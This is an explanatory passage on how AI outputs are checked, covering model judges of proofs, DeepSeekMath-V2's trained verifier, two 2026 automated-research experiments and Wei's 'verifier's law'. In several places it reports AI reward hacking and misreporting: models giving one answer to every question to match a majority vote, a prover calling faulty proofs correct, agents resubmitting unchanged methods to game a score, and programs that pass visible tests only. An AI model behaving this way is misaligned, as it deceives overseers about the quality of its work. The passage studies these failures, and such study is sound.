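Even all three relations don't define the median. A function that drops the smallest and largest elements and averages the rest satisfies all three, but for [1, 2, 3, 10, 11] it returns 5 instead of 3. Someone also has to think of useful relations. In Luu's experiment with coding agents, just telling them to use metamorphic testing brought no clear improvement.

A consistency check looks for contradictions within an answer or between several answers. If the regional sales in a company's report don't add up to the stated total, at least one figure is wrong, though the check doesn't show which. Consistent answers can still be wrong. Some models rewarded for matching the majority vote learned to give the same answer to every question, which made them perfectly consistent.

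A computer can check parts of some larger claims. A program can't decide whether a research paper is important, but it can rerun the paper's code and compare the results with the printed tables. This rules out invented or miscopied numbers, but not a badly designed experiment that gives the same misleading result every time. *TCSAlgBench* (2026), a benchmark of research-level proofs in theoretical computer science, checks that statements cited from earlier work match the originals before it judges a proof. A proof can pass this check and still apply a theorem where its conditions don't hold.

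Later outcomes can show that a prediction was wrong, although other causes may obscure the result. Someone who stays healthy on bison and broccoli might have stayed healthy anyway, so testing the diet requires a comparison group as well as time. Researchers can avoid the wait by asking a model about past events from after its training data ended. Bowkis and colleagues suggest doing this with completed research projects whose results the researchers know but the model doesn't.

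### Model critics and judges

Partial checks leave much of an answer unexamined, so people also use models as reviewers. In 2024, OpenAI trained CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that pointed out bugs to people reviewing code. For its training, people inserted bugs into code and described them, so they knew what a good critique should find. OpenAI reported that reviewers did better with CriticGPT's help more than half the time.

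A critic of this kind doesn't need to be reliable on its own, because the person can check each fault it reports, which is often easier than finding one. In 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek had mathematicians label proofs for training, a model first wrote several critiques of each proof, and the mathematicians reviewed the faults it listed. This arrangement helps less with faults the critic misses, particularly if a clean report makes the reviewer less careful.

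Without an external oracle, a language model can judge the answer itself. Mathematical proofs written in ordinary prose are a good test of such judges because experts can usually establish whether a proof is right. *QEDBENCH* (2026), which compares model judges with PhD-level experts on university mathematics, reports that verdicts from standard model-judging methods correlate poorly with expert opinion. In *LemmaBench* (2026), which uses lemmas from recent research, experts confirmed 67–83% of the proofs that a model judge had accepted.

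*TCSAlgBench* had a better result. It accepts a proof if GPT-5.5 passes it in at least two of three separate judgements. One of its authors reviewed ten accepted proofs and found all ten correct. The sample is small, though. If a quarter of all accepted proofs were wrong, ten random ones would still all be correct about 6% of the time.

Judges can also favour features unrelated to correctness. *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026) cites research on verbosity bias (a preference for longer answers) and self-preference bias (a preference for the judge's own output). A model trained on such a judge's verdicts can learn to produce the favoured feature, as happened with the judge that approved a stock opening phrase.

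Written rubrics make a judge's standard explicit by listing what earns or loses marks, but two reasonable rubrics can disagree about the same proof. One rubric in *QEDBENCH* lets a proof omit steps that a specialist would find trivial. DeepSeek's rubric for its proof judge withholds full marks from a proof that cites a published result without proving it, a standard that many ordinary research papers would fail. A rubric also doesn't guarantee that the judge applies it impartially, and *Not All Proofs Are Equal* cites a work on self-preference in grading with rubrics.

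Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, tested 20 models as graders of competition proofs. They planted errors in correct solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, choosing errors that should lose a known number of marks under the official-style marking scheme. This produced 48 solutions with grades from 0 to 7. The models graded with the marking scheme and a correct solution in one setting, and with neither in the other.

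Two human experts agreed with each other more than any model agreed with them. Their quadratic weighted kappa was 0.76, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, and large disagreements count more than small ones. But the experts gave the same grade only 58% of the time and came within one mark 85% of the time, so a model could be a useful grader without matching either expert exactly.

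Ospanov and colleagues improved the models' grading by having a model write a defence of each possible grade and repeatedly judge how convincing the defences were, with more attempts on the promising ones. This raised kappa by 26.4% over an earlier grader. As when GPT-4 reasoned before judging, the gain came from extra computation, not outside information.

Some judges also distinguish steps they couldn't confirm from steps they found to be wrong, according to *Turing Agent* (2026). A human reviewer can then start with the unconfirmed steps instead of rereading the whole proof.

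### DeepSeek's trained judge of proofs

In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) provide the strongest evidence that a checker need not be formal. Without using a proof assistant, they trained a model to judge informal proofs, then used its judgements to train a model that writes them.

They collected 17,503 competition problems, had a model write proofs, and asked mathematicians to score a sample. A complete and rigorous proof scored 1, a generally sound one with small gaps scored 0.5, and a fundamentally wrong one scored 0. The judge, which they call the verifier, learned to write a critique and predict the mathematician's score. If *s* is the mathematician's score and *s*′ is the verifier's, the reward for the prediction was

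1 − |*s*′ − *s*|

Under this reward, a verifier that correctly gave a bad proof 0 earned full marks even if the fault it described didn't exist. Shao and colleagues therefore trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to check whether the faults in a critique were real and justified the score. Mathematicians graded critiques to provide its training data. After the meta-verifier's rating was added to the reward, the average quality of critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96 and the accuracy of the scores stayed the same. Those quality ratings came from the meta-verifier itself, so they are weaker evidence than an independent assessment would be.

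The model that writes proofs also had to assess its own work. Before this training, it tended to declare its proofs correct even when the verifier easily found faults. Its new reward combined the two tasks:

reward = 0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × self-assessment score

The self-assessment score is high when the model predicts the verifier's score and describes real faults. A wrong proof earns 0 if the model labels it correct, and 0.24 if the model accurately describes what is wrong with it. A correct proof with an accurate assessment earns 1. The model therefore earns some reward for reporting errors and much more for fixing them.

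As the proofs improved, their errors became harder to find, and the mathematicians took longer to label each proof. In the last two rounds of training, software produced all the labels. It collected many critiques of each proof and used the meta-verifier to discard invented faults. It gave a proof full marks only if no faults remained, and it dropped unclear cases. Shao and colleagues report that these labels agreed well with expert judgement.

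For the hardest problems, the system started with 64 proofs, generated 64 critiques of each, and revised the best proofs for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if a proof passed all 64 checks. Repeated checks help only to the extent that their errors differ.

Mathematicians then graded the final proofs.

| Competition | Problems | Fully solved |
|---|---|---|
| International Mathematical Olympiad 2025 | 6 | 5 |
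| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024 | 6 | 4 |
| Putnam 2024, for undergraduates | 12 | 11 |

The system scored 118 out of 120 on the Putnam, and the best human contestant scored 90. Its proofs passed all 64 checks on the problems it fully solved, and on the others it usually identified real faults in its own proofs. These results strongly suggest that checkers don't have to be formal to help.

The trained judge still has an error rate that somebody has to measure for each kind of problem, whereas Lean's kernel guarantees that a proof is correct, apart from bugs. The experts worked with DeepSeek, and the problems were public before the model came out, so it may have seen some solutions. Competition proofs are also short, and experts largely agree on what makes one correct. The lower acceptance rates in *LemmaBench* suggest that research mathematics is harder to judge, although it used different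 problems and judges.

The method also depended on outside information from mathematicians, who supplied the original scores and the grades for critiques. The verifier then extended these judgments to new proofs. Their input probably helps explain why training didn't collapse, as it has when a model's only reward was agreement with itself.

### Research with and without a score

Research has no general oracle, but the answers to some research questions can be scored. Two experiments from 2026 used Claude Opus 4.8 as the researcher, one on open-ended questions and one on problems with measurable results.

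Kirgis and colleagues took the central questions of two unpublished NeurIPS submissions and gave each to an agent. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when the data given to a certain kind of model has changed in character. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model usage and access to GPUs to write a paper. The researchers who wrote the original submissions then reviewed the agents' papers.

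The agents did all the engineering. They surveyed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments, and their code could reproduce every result. The original authors found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas, but rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had tested ideas on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets, dropped those ideas after weak negative results, and never returned to a more promising approach. One agent had planned 42 hours of open-ended exploration but settled on a method after five hours.

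Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave agents ten kinds of bad behaviour to reduce in small open models, including deception, giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs, and reward hacking. Each problem had three to five benchmarks. The measure on each one was the share of the possible improvement that the agent achieved:

(new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

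Raising a score from 0.6 to 0.8 therefore counted as 0.5. The overall score was the geometric mean of these values, which is zero if any score fails to improve, so an agent couldn't succeed by improving only on the easiest benchmark.

Five agents worked on each problem in parallel, sharing their results and training a model for about 30 minutes per attempt. For all ten problems, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The improvements largely held in an automated audit with multi-turn conversations and on models up to 4.7 times larger. The variety of the checks mattered, because the improvement did not generalise when the agents optimised for only one benchmark.

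Chen and colleagues also collected ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers for seven of the problems. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, but the comparison favors the agents. The researchers had up to eight hours to propose a method and couldn't revise it after seeing a result, while the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. Picking the highest of many noisy scores also overstates how good the winning method is.

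| | Kirgis and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the measures | The agent | People, in advance |
| Feedback | Written reviews from AI tools | A score after each attempt |
| Attempts | One paper, revised repeatedly | About 150 methods per problem |
| Standard for success | A paper fit for a leading conference | Better behaviour than the untrained model |
| Final judge | Authors who knew an AI wrote the paper | Benchmarks and automated audits |

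The main model was the same, so its general ability can't explain the difference in results. The scores probably explain much of it. An agent that gets a score after every half-hour of training can try many ideas and keep the best, so it doesn't need to be good at judging which is most promising. Chen and colleagues started agents from human ideas in 30 further runs, which did no better than runs where the agents chose their own direction. In open-ended research, by contrast, a poor early choice determined the rest of the project.

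But the lack of a verdict only partly explains the failures. Kirgis and colleagues had the agents send their drafts to AI reviewers. A separate copy of the model, which saw only the finished paper, never recommended acceptance and raised many of the faults that the human experts later described. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of designing better experiments. They also gave too much weight to one outside tool's recommendation to accept early drafts.

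The reviews may have been accurate but not very useful. They mixed the most serious faults with many minor ones, and a series of "weak reject" verdicts doesn't show which revision brought the paper closer to acceptance, whereas the benchmarks ranked every attempt. It is also unclear whether the reviewers could recognise good work, because both papers were poor and a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate.

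The tasks also differed in difficulty. Improving a small model's benchmark scores is a much narrower goal than writing a publishable paper, and the agents' best methods might not have satisfied conference reviewers either. Kirgis and colleagues tested only two questions, and their reviewers may have preferred their own approaches. When the team repeated one question with GPT-5.6 Sol and different agent software, most of the same failures appeared, so a fault in the original software is a less likely explanation. To isolate the effect of the score, researchers would have to give the same agents the same question twice, once with a trustworthy score and once with only written reviews.

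The score also gave agents an incentive to game it. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method so that random variation might raise its score. The open-ended experiment found no significant reward hacking. Its agents abandoned attractive claims when the evidence went against them, and their papers failed for other reasons.

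### The verifier's law

Wei proposes a general rule, which he calls the verifier's law. The ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how easy the task is to verify, and AI will eventually solve every task that is solvable and easy to verify. He lists five properties that make a task suitable:

1. People agree on what a good answer is.
2. Checking one takes seconds.
3. Many checks can run at once.
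4. The verdict closely follows the real quality of the answer.
5. The check can rank answers, instead of only accepting or rejecting them.

The two research experiments fit this pattern. The alignment problems had agreed measures that could rank methods, while the open-ended questions had no such measures. The experiments are indirect evidence, however, because the law is about training a model, and neither experiment changed the agents' own parameters.

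Wei's historical evidence is that AI has solved most benchmarks, and that most benchmarks are easy to verify. This evidence is weaker than it appears because, as he notes, benchmarks that are hard to verify rarely become popular. As a result, few benchmarks test whether AI can do tasks that are hard to verify.

Ease of verification also isn't fixed. Wei points out that people can improve it by preparing an answer key or a good set of tests, and *DeepSeekMath-V2* improved it by using mathematicians' scores to train a judge. This is consistent with the law but makes it harder to test. If people call a task verifiable only after a model has learned it, no result could count against the law. To test it, they would need to measure how well the check works before training begins.

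The fourth property causes the most trouble in practice. Wei says that any layperson can quickly verify whether a website like Instagram is working. They can see whether the pages load, but not whether the site would lose data in a power failure or let a stranger read private messages, so their check has a high false acceptance rate. Training against it would make a model good at building websites that appear to work, much as agents in *SpecBench* wrote programs that passed the visible tests and failed the hidden ones. The law is therefore most useful as a prediction about what a check measures, which may be less than the task people have in mind.

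### Whether skill carries over from checkable tasks

Verification would matter less if models could learn general skills from checkable tasks and apply them elsewhere. According to Bowkis and colleagues, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expressed the view in a 2026 interview that reinforcement learning on an ever wider range of mostly checkable tasks will also improve performance on tasks that nobody can check directly.

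Practice at debugging software could plausibly help with planning experiments, because both require noticing when an explanation doesn't fit the evidence. The agents in the open-ended experiment proposed sensible hypotheses, and their papers improved when the model reasoned for longer. The methods that Chen and colleagues found also worked outside the benchmarks used to select them. That is evidence of transfer between measures, though the audits and the unseen benchmark were also checks that researchers could run.

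Evidence from mathematics, however, suggests that transfer can be limited even between closely related tasks. Shao and colleagues report that models trained only to get the right final answer to competition problems still often wrote invalid proofs and often accepted proofs with obvious faults. The models' proofs improved after training with a judge that examined the reasoning. Models trained on a wider mixture of tasks might do better.

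Bowkis and colleagues also dispute a common argument for transfer, which is that models trained heavily on code and mathematics write well. Writing has no precise specification, but people can usually recognise good writing. Developers can therefore train models directly on human feedback on their writing, so a model's good writing doesn't show that skill has transferred from code or mathematics.

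The deeper difficulty is measuring whether training on an easier task improves performance on the final one, which nobody can tell if nobody can reliably judge the final task. A model trained to predict the results of honesty tests might learn what makes a model honest, or only what affects scores on those particular tests. Human approval doesn't show whether the training helped if people make systematic errors on the final task, because training then favours the mistakes they are least likely to notice.

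One proposal for avoiding this difficulty is to break a hard judgement into smaller ones. In AI debate, for example, two models argue for opposite answers and a person judges the point on which they disagree. Bowkis and colleagues think such methods could help, but say that some of the smaller questions still require difficult judgement and that existing methods have no good way to combine uncertain answers that share assumptions.

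They therefore suggest studying tasks that are hard for the people supervising the model but have answers that somebody else knows. Non-experts could supervise a model on a question that specialists can settle, or a model could work on a research problem whose results came out after its training or are still unpublished. Researchers could train one copy of a model on more checkable tasks, leave another copy as it was, and have experts grade both on the same open-ended questions without knowing which copy wrote which answer.
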